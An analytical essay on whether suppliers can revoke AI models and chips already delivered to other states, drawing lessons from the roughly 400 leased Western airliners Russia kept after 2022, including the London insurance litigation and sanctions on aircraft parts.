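# Revoking deployed AI models: lessons from the leased aircraft Russia kept

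## What it means to revoke something already delivered

Revocation means ending a recipient's ability to use something a supplier has already handed over, against the recipient's will. A lender does this when it repossesses a borrower's car. Revocation is harder between countries because the other party may be a recipient state, meaning a government that holds the goods or has legal power over whoever holds them. Such a government can rewrite the law and close the border.

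The question now arises for AI because many countries are building AI systems on foreign technology. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries that aim to bring AI under national control. India's programme, Chavez's leading example, still depends on American chips. A supplier on good terms with such a country today may later want to take back what it supplied.

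Aircraft leasing is a recent and well-documented test of revocation. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines had over 500 leased airliners worth about $10 billion, according to Walker's *For International Aviation, Russia-Ukraine War Ushers in an Era of Cost, Risk*. The foreign owners had contracts that let them end the leases, courts to enforce them in, and sanctions law that required them to pull out. They demanded their aircraft back, but most of those in Russia stayed there. Three years later, 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of London barristers' chambers, wrote that most of the jets in the resulting insurance litigation were still in Russia and carrying passengers.

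Whether an AI supplier could do better than the aircraft owners depends on what it still controls after delivery. The owners controlled very little because of how leasing works.

### How an airline comes to fly a jet it does not own

Renting airliners lets an airline expand quickly without raising the money to buy them, as Gordon (2022) explained in *Russia sets plan to steal $10 billion worth of foreign planes*, published in Fortune. The lessor, usually a specialist company, owns the aircraft, while the airline's pilots fly it and the airline keeps it in its own hangars. Some Russian carriers owned almost none of the aircraft they flew. The charter airlines Royal Flight and Blue Connect had 15 aircraft between them in February 2022, all owned by lessors in the EU, Britain and the United States, according to *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English High Court judgment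 on the lessors' insurance.

A third party, the state that registers the aircraft, also has a say. Under the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and only one state at a time can validly do so. That state also issues or validates the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, which certifies that it is fit to fly. Every aircraft on an international flight must carry this certificate, and other member states must recognise it if the standards for issuing or validating it meet the international minimum.

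A jet need not be registered in its airline's home country. Many of the jets in Russian fleets were registered in Bermuda, which made Bermuda's aviation authority responsible for their airworthiness. A registry can take away a jet's right to fly abroad by suspending its airworthiness certificate. It has much less power over domestic flights, because the treaty's rule on certificates covers international navigation and the treaty leaves each state sovereign over its own airspace.

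Lessors have long worried about an airline that stops paying in a country whose courts are slow or unfriendly. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 is the main response to this risk. UNIDROIT (2011), the intergovernmental body behind the treaty, explained that because the sums are so large, financiers need confidence that the law will enforce their rights if the customer defaults. Goode (2024), in *The Aircraft Protocol to the Cape Town Convention*, counted 85 states that had ratified the Convention and 82 that had ratified its aircraft protocol, plus the European Union in each case.

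If the airline defaults, Article 10 of the Convention (reproduced in South Africa's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act* (2007)) allows the lessor to end the lease and take possession of the aircraft, or to ask a court to order this. If the airline has agreed to it, the *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2001) also allows the lessor to deregister the aircraft and move it out of the country.

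To speed this up, the airline can sign an irrevocable deregistration and export request authorisation, which the registry records. Only the lessor or its nominee can then exercise those two remedies, and the airline cannot cancel the document without the lessor's written consent. The authorities must "expeditiously co-operate", and in states that have accepted a further article, they have five working days to act once a lessor tells them that a court has granted the remedy.

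Russia had agreed to most of this. The Cape Town Convention Academic Project's *Country Summary Note Russian Federation* dates the Convention's entry into force there to 1 September 2011. Russia at first left out the scheme for irrevocable authorisations but later accepted it, with effect from 1 August 2013, according to Clifford Chance's *Russia is making subsequent declarations to the Cape Town Convention* (2013).

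Russian officials therefore had a formal duty to help foreign lessors get their jets out. Registries friendly to the lessors controlled deregistration, which was half of the process. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022), a paper from the UN's aviation agency, notes that the Irish and Bermudan registries refused to deregister any aircraft unless its owner asked. But the other half, export, required the cooperation of the state where the aircraft stood, and Russia had decided to keep them.

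### Four ways AI reaches another state

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. The four common ways of delivering AI differ in who holds the file and who holds the chips.

With hosted access the customer holds neither. A ministry sends its question over a network, and a server belonging to the supplier or its cloud partner runs the model and returns the answer. The ministry has its own data, its login details and any software it has written around the service. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) lists accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure as the things American cloud companies keep for themselves.

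"Hosted" describes who operates the servers, which may still be inside the recipient's borders. Amazon, for example, runs a European Sovereign Cloud with staff who live in the EU. German police can reach a machine in Germany no matter who operates it. But the operator can still withdraw access to a model. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, the company complied by disabling them for everyone.

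Some customers will not let their data leave the building, so the supplier can install a model on the customer's own network. Google, for example, sells a cloud that can run fully air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. A model can run inside such a system only if a copy of its weights is there too, on machines that the customer guards. The supplier still has its original copy, a contract about permitted use, and the next version, which it can decline to send. It may also have encrypted the installed weights so that the customer can run the model without reading them, though that protection is only as good as the chip that decrypts them.

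An open-weight release doesn't even involve negotiating a contract. The developer posts the file online, usually with a licence attached, and anyone can download it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published models this way. Each downloader gets a complete working model and needs only the chips to run it. The developer keeps whatever legal claims the licence gives it but has no reliable list of who has copies.

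AI chips can also be shipped abroad and installed in a data centre there. The recipient state, or a company under its law, then possesses the hardware and can choose to run a domestic model, an open-weight model, or a foreign supplier's model under contract. Often the operator has bought the chips outright, in which case the maker lacks even the legal title that the aircraft lessors had.

American officials have used this kind of local possession as a selling point. consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, offering governments AI "within your borders, under your control". In the February essay, Chavez is less sure about the control, because even where local firms build and run the facility, the advanced chips, leading models and cloud software still come from American companies or remain under their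 control.

A single deal can mix these arrangements. The packages that the US government plans to promote through its American AI Exports Program combine hardware, cloud services, models and applications. The supplier of such a package might be able to switch off the model but have no control over the chips, or the reverse.

### Three conditions for a working revocation

For a supplier to take back the use of something it has delivered, three things have to be true together:

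1. The supplier still controls something that the recipient needs.
2. The recipient cannot replace that thing, or find a way round it, in time.
3. The supplier is willing to act.

A supplier can own a product without controlling it. The lessors owned their jets throughout, and a developer may hold the copyright in a model that a foreign army is running. Control depends on whether the supplier can withhold something the recipient must keep getting, such as a running server, a cryptographic key or a spare part. Politicians call any such means of stopping a delivered product a kill switch. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said one aim of its new legislation was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez uses the term more narrowly, for the American government's power to cut off access or updates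 through sanctions and export controls.

The aircraft case shows how quickly a substitute can appear. The lessors' side controlled one thing that Russian airlines needed, the certificates of airworthiness. As Butcher sets out, Bermuda announced on 12 March 2022 that it had suspended them, and on 14 March President Putin signed a law that let Russia's own agency issue replacements. The replacements were poor and useful mainly for domestic flights, but a country of Russia's size has many of those.

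"In time" is the part of the condition that varies most. A hospital that depends on a model to read scans could be in trouble within an hour of losing it, whereas a ministry that uses one to draft letters can spend a month moving to a rival product. Recipients can also prepare for a cutoff. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if an order forces the company to stop service there. Similarly, a country that fears losing access to a better model can keep an open-weight one on a local server as a backup.

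The lessors had little choice about ending their leases, because EU rules required them to wind up existing ones by 28 March 2022. With AI, the decision to revoke may belong to a company, its government, or both. Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract a provider has signed. A provider can also act without an order, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service. Either the company or the government may hesitate, because each visible cut-off gives other customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

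Compensation is easy to confuse with revocation, but it leaves the asset with whoever kept it. According to the summary of the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the court found that the lessors had lost their aircraft on 10 March 2022, when a Russian export ban took effect, and that their war-risk insurers had to pay. The aircraft and engines in the case were insured for more than $4.5 billion. By Walker's account, some Russian carriers have also bought jets they had withheld, with help from about $4 billion of state money. Such payments cover all or nearly all of the owner's loss, which may be enough for a lessor. They would be little use to an AI supplier that objects to what a recipient is doing with a model, because the recipient would go on doing it.

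The other is refusing future supply. The Russian airline Smartavia had planned to take 40 new Airbus jets direct from the factory, but the war ended that plan. Losing those jets did not by itself ground any of the 14 aircraft Smartavia already flew. Export controls on chips mostly work the same way, by stopping the next shipment. In spring 2026, American officials called their promise of continued access to chips for the United Arab Emirates "ironclad". That promise also concerns future supply, and it leaves open whether anyone could disable the chips the Emirates already have. The two kinds of revocation are harder to separate when a delivered product needs a steady flow of parts or updates, because refusing those gradually makes the product unusable.

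### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

A lessor can repossess an aircraft by physically taking it back. Because the aircraft is a single object, the airline then no longer has it, and anyone can check by looking in the hangar. A model's weights are a file that can be copied exactly. A recipient can return a disk, or delete the model in front of an inspector, and still have another copy in a different building. Repossession therefore has no real equivalent once a readable copy has left the supplier's control.

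Aircraft also wear out, and a jet that goes without parts and inspections becomes dangerous. A file of weights will give the same quality of answers in ten years as it does today. The model can fall behind newer ones, and the chips that run it will eventually fail, but neither lets the supplier choose when it stops working.

An airliner on an international route also lands in other countries, where its owner can ask the local authorities to hold it. The lessors got some of their jets back in Turkey, Egypt and Mexico. But model weights and the chips in a data centre never need to leave the country. No treaty gives an AI model a nationality or a certificate that third countries ask to see, so a supplier cannot count on foreign officials to check for either.

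One difference between leased aircraft and AI models favours the supplier. A lessor wants its aircraft back in a condition to rent out again, with a full set of maintenance records. "Unless you have those records, the aircraft is virtually worthless," the aviation consultant Quentin Brasie told the New York Times, as quoted by Gordon. An AI supplier has its own copy of the model and doesn't need the customer's back, so it only has to make that copy stop working or make it useless.

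Hosted access is closer to selling seats on a plane that the supplier flies itself, and it has no counterpart in leasing. The customer never holds a copy of the model, so they have nothing to keep when access ends.

Chips fall somewhere between a jet and a model file. Like a jet, a chip is a physical object that ages, and a buyer cannot copy it as it could a file. But a chip stays in one rack for its working life, so its former owner has no chance to repossess it at an airport, as a jet's owner might.

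## Legal title and repossession: the aircraft in Russia

Owners used their legal title to recover some aircraft. Nearly all of these were already abroad when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, or flew out in the two weeks before Moscow banned their export on 10 March. After that date the owners still had their legal rights but could enforce them almost nowhere. The English High Court later had to decide which insurers should pay for the lost jets, and Butcher's judgment reconstructs those two weeks day by day.

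### Sanctions, terminations and the export ban

The United States tightened its export controls on the day of the invasion. The EU followed on 25 February with a ban on supplying aircraft to anyone in Russia or for use there, and gave companies until 28 March to wind down existing leases. Britain's rules of 1 March allowed no wind-down period. Sanctions required the lessors to end their leases but gave them no new way to recover the aircraft. Russian officials also knew from the EU's deadline how long they had to act, and they needed only half that time.

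AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, began recalling its jets before the European Commission had confirmed that the ban covered leasing. On 26 February it asked its Russian customers to fly its jets to France, Spain or Ireland. On 2 March it sent termination notices for some jets that were outside Russia, and it eventually recovered twelve of these. By 10 March it had terminated all its Russian leases.

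Terminating a lease ended the airline's right to keep and fly the jet, and gave the lessor a document to show a foreign registry or airport authority. It had little practical effect inside Russia, because somebody still had to fly the jet out. The lessors concluded that they could not recover anything on Russian soil, which Butcher considered reasonable.

The Russian government pressured the airlines before it passed any law. On Saturday 26 February, the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, a former head of Aeroflot, met airline executives in Moscow. Butcher found that, at or just before that meeting, the government directed the state-controlled Aeroflot group to keep its aircraft. The next day, news outlets reported a warning from the Prosecutor General that helping a foreign state or organisation against Russia's security could amount to treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.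 The warning was worded generally, but an executive considering sending a jet to Ireland had good reason to worry about it.

Between 2 and 4 March, the federal aviation agency and its regional offices sent telegrams to the airlines. Airlines had to report any demand from a lessor. If a foreign registry annulled a jet's airworthiness certificate, they had to tell the agency and not ground the jet on their own initiative. One regional office told airlines to apply to register their foreign jets in Russia. Another telegram called for "special control" over access to the jets' technical records, which the lessors would also have needed. The transport ministry's own lawyers reportedly said such telegrams had no legal force.

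On 5 March the agency recommended on its website that airlines stop flying foreign-registered leased jets out of Russia from 6 March and end return flights from 8 March, citing a "high risk of detention or arrest" abroad. Butcher treated the recommendation as a government restraint because airlines would have understood it as a ban and largely obeyed it. It kept the jets away from foreign airports, the only places where the lessors' title still had practical force.

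Russia imposed a formal export ban within days. President Putin signed a decree on 8 March that provided for export restrictions, and the government applied it to aircraft and engines in Resolution 311, in force from 10 March. The companion Resolution 312 let jets go to Russia's partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, such as Kazakhstan, but only with a permit from the transport ministry. Both resolutions exempted vehicles engaged in international transport, so a jet could arguably still leave on an ordinary flight abroad. In May the government amended Resolution 311 to remove the exemption for jets leaving Russia to return to a lessor in an "unfriendly" state. From 10 March, an airline that wanted to honour a termination notice therefore needed the state's permission.

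The foreign registries still supported the lessors, but the law of 14 March let Russia replace the airworthiness certificates that Bermuda had suspended two days earlier. Resolution 411, in force from 23 March, let airlines put a leased jet on the Russian register without the lessor's consent or proof that the old registry had released it. The lessors' control over deregistration therefore no longer helped them, and jets ended up on two registers at once.

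By the EU's deadline of 28 March, there was very little left to wind down. Six days earlier, Savelyev had told a parliamentary committee that almost 800 aircraft had moved to the Russian register. "The aircraft are staying here," he said. He added, when asked, that jets sent to the West for servicing would not be released, because "we took someone else's property".

### How one jet came back

Butcher describes AerCap's procedure for grounding jets that were still flying abroad. AerCap tracked an aircraft or learned its destination from the airline. Once the jet had left Russian airspace or landed, AerCap terminated the lease, if it had not already done so, and obtained a letter from the registry confirming that the jet's airworthiness certificate was no longer valid. It then sent the lease termination and the registry's letter to the aviation authority at the destination and asked it to ground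 the aircraft.

On 3 March, a jet leased to Azur Air, Russia's largest charter airline, was in the Dominican Republic. AerCap tried to stop it from leaving, but the local authority let it go, and it flew back to Russia.

Azur, a partner of a Turkish tour operator, was willing to help. It first tried to send the jet to Turkey but could not get a flight permit because owners had repossessed so many leased aircraft there. On 6 March it obtained a permit for Egypt. Azur told AerCap that after landing it would "pull some of the circuit plugs" and declare a technical fault, to give AerCap time to apply for the jet's arrest. The jet flew to Egypt on 7 March, and the plan partly worked. The Irish ambassador in Cairo reported that Russia was pressing Egypt not to return leased aircraft to their owners. AerCap got the jet only after its representatives met Egypt's aviation minister in October, seven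 months after it had landed.

AerCap had valid title, a cooperative registry, an airline willing to fake a breakdown and a European ambassador's help, and it still took that long. The procedure hardly ever worked without the airline's help. Leaving aside aircraft that were abroad for maintenance or due for return, AerCap recovered jets only from charter airlines with Turkish connections: one from Azur, eight of ten from Royal Flight and Blue Connect, and nine of 17 from Nordwind. The airline cooperated in all of those cases except one, a Nordwind jet that the authorities stopped in Turkey on 2 March. Egypt let several other jets leave despite AerCap's requests to ground them.

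Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, another large lessor, had a similar experience. One of its executives, David Houlihan, flew to Moscow on 6 March and spent most of a week visiting the airlines. Nordwind then tipped him off that one of his company's jets was on its way to Mexico City, where the lessor recovered it.

AerCap, an Irish leasing company, made its last repossession attempt in Sri Lanka. An Aeroflot jet landed there on 2 June 2022, and AerCap won a court order for its arrest the same day. Russia threatened to withdraw a facility for exporting oil and gas to Sri Lanka, and Aeroflot announced that it would stop flying there. The authorities released the jet on 6 June. Russia was able to undo the court order in four days because Sri Lanka needed Russian fuel more than it needed to please AerCap.

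### How many aircraft Russia kept

Published totals range from about 400 to about 800, mostly because they count different things. The clearest series comes from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, as reported in Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). Russian airlines had 515 leased aircraft when the full-scale war began. Foreign authorities seized some, and airlines returned or bought others, which left 407, or about four in five. The share that stayed in Russia was probably a little higher, because the jets that airlines bought early on also stayed.

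Savelyev gave different figures in speeches that Butcher quotes. In March 2023 he said the lessors had wanted 595 aircraft back. He put Russia's losses at 78 aircraft on one occasion and 75 on another, about a quarter of which had been abroad for maintenance. A government plan from June 2022 mentions about 700 passenger aircraft leased from foreign lessors of every kind, which would include lessors in friendly countries such as China and possibly Irish companies with Russian owners. The head of one cargo group ultimately owned three of his own airline's jets through such companies.

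| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| almost 800 | Aircraft moved to the Russian register by 22 March 2022 | Savelyev, in Butcher |
| about 700 | Passenger aircraft leased from any foreign lessor, April 2022 | Russian government, in Butcher |
| 595 | Aircraft that lessors wanted back | Savelyev, in Butcher |
| 515 | Leased aircraft in Russian fleets at the start of the war | Meduza |
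| 407 | Those left after seizures, returns and early purchases | Meduza |
| 147 | Aircraft in the London insurance judgment of June 2025 | Butcher |
| 75 or 78 | Aircraft that Russia lost abroad | Savelyev, in Butcher |

### Why the court dated the loss to 10 March

The dispute over the 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines reached the High Court because the lessors' insurers disagreed about who should pay. Each lessor had bought two kinds of cover. According to the court's summary of Butcher's judgment, the "all risks" insurers would be liable if the airlines had kept the jets for commercial reasons, and the "war risks" insurers would be liable if the Russian government had caused the loss. The trial took five months and involved more than 50 barristers.

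Butcher first had to decide when an aircraft that is still visibly flying counts as lost. He held that it is lost if the owner has, more likely than not, lost possession permanently, which for an aircraft means for the rest of its commercial life. The war-risks insurers had argued that a jet is lost only when its owner has no realistic prospect of getting it back, which their barrister put at a chance of 10% or less. Butcher thought this too strict, because an owner who does not know where a thing is, or who has it, could seldom prove the chance was so low. AerCap had wanted a looser requirement than permanence, under which it would be enough to show that the jets would not come back within a reasonable time.

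The court applied this test to the facts on each possible date and used later events only as a check. Until about 8 March 2022, a quick end to the war still seemed possible. No airline had firmly decided to keep its jets for good, and a few were still returning some. A fair observer would have called recovery uncertain but not unlikely. By 10 March, Russia had banned exports, and the sanctions that had provoked the ban were going to last. The ban had an end date, but Butcher thought the government would renew it for as long as it needed to, as it then did. Even if sanctions ended years later, the jets would have spent those years flying or standing idle in Russia, so their return would still have been improbable.

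Houlihan's evidence pointed to almost the same day. He told the court that by 9 March he was aware that "I wasn't going to get any aircraft back". He said the jets were already being kept covertly, and the new resolutions made this overt.

The war-risks insurers had a reasonable argument about cause, because some airlines plainly wanted to keep their fleets. The chief executive of Smartavia told a colleague on 26 February that returning its jets would "kill his business", and AerCap later complained that no other Russian airline had been so unhelpful. But even Smartavia's owner waited for instructions from the government, and in mid-March the airline told a lessor there were signs that any carrier that returned aircraft would be shut down.

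Other airlines would have gladly given up some of their aircraft. AirBridgeCargo flew freight between Asia, Europe and the United States, and once those routes closed it had no use for its jumbo jets and had to pay to store them. In May 2022 it asked for permission to export its entire fleet of 18. It did not get permission, and in September one of its managers told a lessor that the government wanted "something in return". In March 2024 it was allowed to return two Boeing 747s, but to a lessor of Chinese origin. The airline S7 needed eight months to send back two Boeing 737 MAX jets, although Russia did not allow them to fly. "We do not control which aircraft remain in the country", its co-owner Tatiana Fileva told the Russian edition of Forbes.

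Butcher held that the government's export ban was the real cause of the loss, since the jets would have stayed whatever the airline wanted. He added that the state kept the aircraft to defeat the sanctions and keep a very large country connected, not as a favour to private airlines. Putin and Savelyev had more or less acknowledged the state's role. At a ceremony in February 2023, the minister thanked the president for keeping the planes in Russia, and Putin answered, "It was you who kept them – I just agreed to it."

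The finding cost AerCap a great deal because its war-risks policy had an overall limit of $1.2 billion, while its losses, after deducting what it had already received from Russia, came to about $2.05 billion. Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets* (2026) reports that the company had sought about $2 billion under its all-risks cover and won just over $1 billion.

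The lessors' contracts were with airlines, and several of those airlines were ready to perform them, but after 10 March that made almost no difference. For the question of whether a supplier can rely on a friendly customer, this part of the judgment matters more than the part on insurance.

### Selling what they could not collect

An owner who has lost possession of something can still sell the title to it. Butcher gave the example of a stolen car. The owner can sell the title, perhaps at a low price, but the sale does not recover the car. Many lessors made similar sales, except that their buyers were on the side of whoever held the aircraft.

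Russia had wanted to pay from early on. Savelyev insisted in June 2022 that "we did not expropriate anything from anyone", since the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts at the central bank. The lessors did not take the money, and sanctions prevented payment in foreign currency. That August the transport ministry offered the largest airlines 15-year loans at 1.5% from the National Wealth Fund, a state savings fund, to buy their leased jets outright. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that few if any such deals would happen, because sanctions forbade foreigners to accept them.

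In August 2023, lessors began making what the judgment calls Russian insurance settlements. In a typical settlement, the lessor agreed with the airline and a Russian insurance company to give up its title to the jet and the remaining lease in exchange for money. AerCap made six such settlements between August and December 2023 and received $1.302 billion. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise received $118.6 million in November for the jets it had leased to Aeroflot.

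Butcher accepted that AerCap had checked its deals carefully against the sanctions, that the deals were its only way to get any value out of Russia promptly, and that it had taken the most the Russian side was willing to pay. The Russians had a strong bargaining position because they already had the aircraft and the government would not let anyone take them away.

Western insurers paid for many of the rest. In one of the earlier settlements, in October 2024, Dubai Aerospace Enterprise settled with the insurer AXA over 19 aircraft, according to Insurance Business' *High Court ruling leaves insurers exposed in $1billion claim*. PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026) puts AerCap's court award at $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines. The award and the Russian settlements together come to about $2.3 billion, and other recoveries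 have brought AerCap's total to roughly $3 billion. The American lessor Air Lease wrote off about $800 million in early 2022 and has since recovered about that much.

On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal gave the insurers Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb permission to appeal against the 2025 judgment. 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*, a note from a barristers' chambers involved in the case, says the appeal will reopen the question of whether there was a "total loss" at all. Earlier that month, the court had refused them permission to contest the interest they owe, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian aircraft policy claims update on permission to appeal applications*.

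A second dispute concerns the insurance that Russian airlines had to buy for the jets they leased. They bought it from Russian insurers, who passed most of the risk on to reinsurers in London and elsewhere. The leases generally required the reinsurance to include a "cut-through" clause, which let a lessor claim directly from the reinsurer. Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid out under the lessors' own policies, thought that the insurers on the airlines' side should have paid first, and sued them for about $340 million.

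Chubb and Fidelis lost their Russian aircraft claims in London in May 2026. Fidelis had paid AerCap $240 million and another lessor about $50 million, and Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). The judge ruled that these payments had not ended the other insurers' liability to the lessors (Picken, 2026, *The Russian Aircraft Litigation*). Chubb and Fidelis must therefore use subrogation, which means taking over the lessor's claim and pursuing it in the lessor's place.

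A separate trial of the lessors' claims under the airlines' policies is listed for late 2026. The reinsurers will argue that Russian law prevents lessors from claiming directly, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. If that argument succeeds, Russian law will have limited the lessors' remedies in a London court as well.

None of this litigation can return an aircraft to its owner. An insurer that pays for a lost jet may take over the owner's claims, but it then has the same problem getting the jet out of Russia.

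The Russian settlements made the airlines' possession lawful. Before a settlement, an airline that flew a withheld jet abroad risked its owner having it arrested, as AerCap briefly did in Sri Lanka. After one, the former owner had no claim to enforce. Meduza reports that Russian airlines had settled with foreign lessors over 204 of the 407 remaining aircraft by 2025.

The other 203 still depend on Russian emergency rules. Resolution 412, adopted in March 2022, lets airlines keep jets that they leased before the war and insure them under Russian rules. It was due to expire at the end of 2024, and the government extended it to the end of 2026. In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed a further extension, to the end of 2028. Keeping an arrangement like this alive costs Moscow a few pages of drafting every two years. (Keeping the aircraft fit to fly is harder, and there the lessors' side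 had more influence.)

### Go First: a slow state that did not want the aircraft

Lessors can also wait a long time to recover aircraft from a country that isn't trying to keep them. The Indian budget airline Go First filed for insolvency in May 2023, and a tribunal froze all claims on its assets to allow for a rescue attempt. India had joined the Cape Town treaties in 2008 but had not yet passed a law giving them priority over its own insolvency rules. When lessors asked the aviation regulator to deregister their jets, it replied that the freeze prevented it from doing so.

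The lessors went to the Delhi High Court, which let them inspect the parked aircraft while the case went on. In October 2023 the Indian government exempted aircraft from insolvency freezes, though people argued about whether the exemption covered an insolvency already under way. On 26 April 2024 the court ordered the regulator to deregister all 54 jets within five working days, and the regulator did so at the start of May.

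The lessors' legal position was arguably weaker in India than in Russia, which had accepted the treaty's scheme for quick deregistration and where no insolvency proceedings stood in the way. Yet their losses in India were limited to about a year of rent and the serious neglect of some aircraft. An Indian judge could give an order to an Indian regulator and expect it to obey, and the government had good reason to fix the law because it wanted foreign lessors to keep doing business with its airlines. Better-drafted treaties and contracts can shorten a delay like India's, but they would not have got aircraft out of Russia, where the government itself had decided to keep them.

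### What ending an AI licence would do

An AI supplier that terminates a licence does much the same thing as a lessor that sends a termination notice. A customer with a readable copy of the model on its own servers loses the right to run it, but the file still works.

This would be enough against some customers. A bank with offices in London and New York has money and staff there, so judges can order it to stop and punish it if it does not. Its own lawyers would probably insist that it delete the copy. A court can also reach a foreign contractor that does business in a country where the supplier can sue. The licence on a model that anyone can download is likewise enforceable only against users a court can reach, and it has other problems too.

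If a recipient state decides to keep a model that one of its ministries runs, the only courts with power over the ministry's server room are that state's own, and the state can change the law they apply, as Russia did within three weeks of the invasion. A foreign judgment might let the supplier seize some property or collect damages. The supplier could also do as AerCap did and sell the recipient what it already has, in this case through a new licence that would make its continued use of the model lawful.

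A private local company that runs the model for its government could be willing to delete it and still end up in AirBridgeCargo's position, with a legal duty to its supplier and a government that forbids it to comply. Its engineers might also face criminal charges at home if they wiped the disks anyway. A supplier judging how safe a delivery is would therefore learn fairly little from the customer's good faith or the penalties in the contract, and more from asking what the customer's government would do.

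The lessors had about two weeks in which a willing airline could still fly a jet to Turkey or Egypt, and they used that time to recover aircraft. An AI supplier would be in a worse position, because a notice period before a model licence ends would mostly help the recipient by giving it time to hide a copy.

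## Withdrawing parts, service and updates

Russia could register a foreign jet without the owner's consent, but Russian airlines still had to maintain it. Companies in the United States and Europe controlled much of what the jets needed, and in early 2022 their governments ordered them to stop supplying it. More than four years later, most of the jets are still in service, although some airlines have a third or more of their fleets grounded.

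### What an airliner needs from abroad

Aircraft parts wear out at very different speeds. Mechanics replace tyres and brakes often, whereas the spinning discs inside an engine last for thousands of flights. An airline must scrap a disc when it reaches a fixed limit, even if it looks sound. Replacement parts come with papers that trace them to an approved maker, because a mechanic often can't tell a good disc from a counterfeit by looking.

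Every few years an engine needs an overhaul at a specialist shop, which takes it apart and rebuilds it using the manufacturer's tools and instructions. For a new type of engine, only a few shops in the world can do this. The manufacturer also revises its maintenance manuals as it discovers defects, so an airline with an old manual may miss an inspection that other airlines have started doing.

The flight computers need software updates and a database of routes, radio beacons and runways. Aviation authorities publish changes to this information every 28 days, so the database goes out of date faster than almost anything else on board. Maintenance records matter too, but the Russian airlines already had them because airlines normally store them, according to *Key Questions About Aircraft In Russia*, a client note from the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

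### What the sanctions cut off

The EU's ban of 25 February 2022 covered aircraft parts and technology as well as whole aircraft. It also prohibited repair, overhaul, modification and every inspection except the pre-flight check, according to the law firm White & Case. The Dutch airline KLM immediately turned back two aircraft on their way to Russia, because the ban meant it could no longer have them serviced there for the flight home.

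The United States had begun requiring a licence for exports of aircraft parts to Russia a day earlier. On 18 March its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), went further and listed 100 aircraft involved in breaches of its rules. Vinson & Elkins explain that anyone who services a listed aircraft in any way now needs a US licence, whatever their nationality and wherever they do the work. A repair shop in Dubai with no American owners therefore risks a US penalty if it changes a listed jet's brakes without a licence. American controls also cover foreign-built aircraft, including many Airbuses, if more than 25% of their content is controlled American technology. As of September 2025, the list had about 300 aircraft, nearly all with Russian operators (BIS, 2025).

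Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting their Russian customers, and the bans also covered technical documents. According to *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*, by a Ukrainian monitoring group and published by BlackSeaNews, people expected this to ground the Russian fleet within months.

### How Russia kept the jets flying

Russian airlines kept buying Western parts through intermediaries. JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* describes the usual route. A part leaves an American or European distributor with papers that name a lawful buyer in a third country, and a broker sends it on to Russia through a shell company that exists only for that transaction. If no Russian shop can repair a component, it goes abroad under a foreign owner's name and comes back after the repair. The trade magazine CargoForwarder's *Russia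 keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) names the Gulf states, Turkey and Azerbaijan among the countries the parts pass through.

The airlines also took parts from jets they could spare. Reports of this had begun by July 2022, and Russia's aviation agency, Rosaviatsia, approved the practice at the end of that year, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*. Freighters that had lost their routes were still worth keeping for their parts. In 2025 Volga-Dnepr, the group that includes AirBridgeCargo, agreed to give Aeroflot eight Boeings solely for dismantling, as RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025) reported.

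Russia itself approved repairs that needed approval from a foreign manufacturer or regulator. FlightGlobal reported in October 2025 that lawmakers were amending the Air Code to allow parts from makers other than the original one, and that Russian maintenance centres were taking on more work on foreign aircraft. Ural Airlines has a programme to keep its Airbus A320s flying beyond 96,000 hours, according to the Ukrainian Foreign Intelligence Service's *russia's Aviation Industry Has No Replacement for Western Aircraft* (2026). Local approval removes the legal obstacle to using a part, but the part may still be poor, and other countries have no duty to trust the approval.

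That matters less to an airline that mostly flies at home. In June 2026 the Aeroflot group carried 3.8 million passengers on domestic routes and 1.3 million on international ones, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot Group's passenger traffic down 4.3% amid flight restrictions in June* (2026). The foreign flights go to countries that have not joined the sanctions. Within a year of the invasion, Russian carriers had added flights to Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to a report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian airlines continue operations with western-made fleet* (2023). Friendly countries could also help with repairs, and Aeroflot has sent Airbuses to Tehran for maintenance, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite*.

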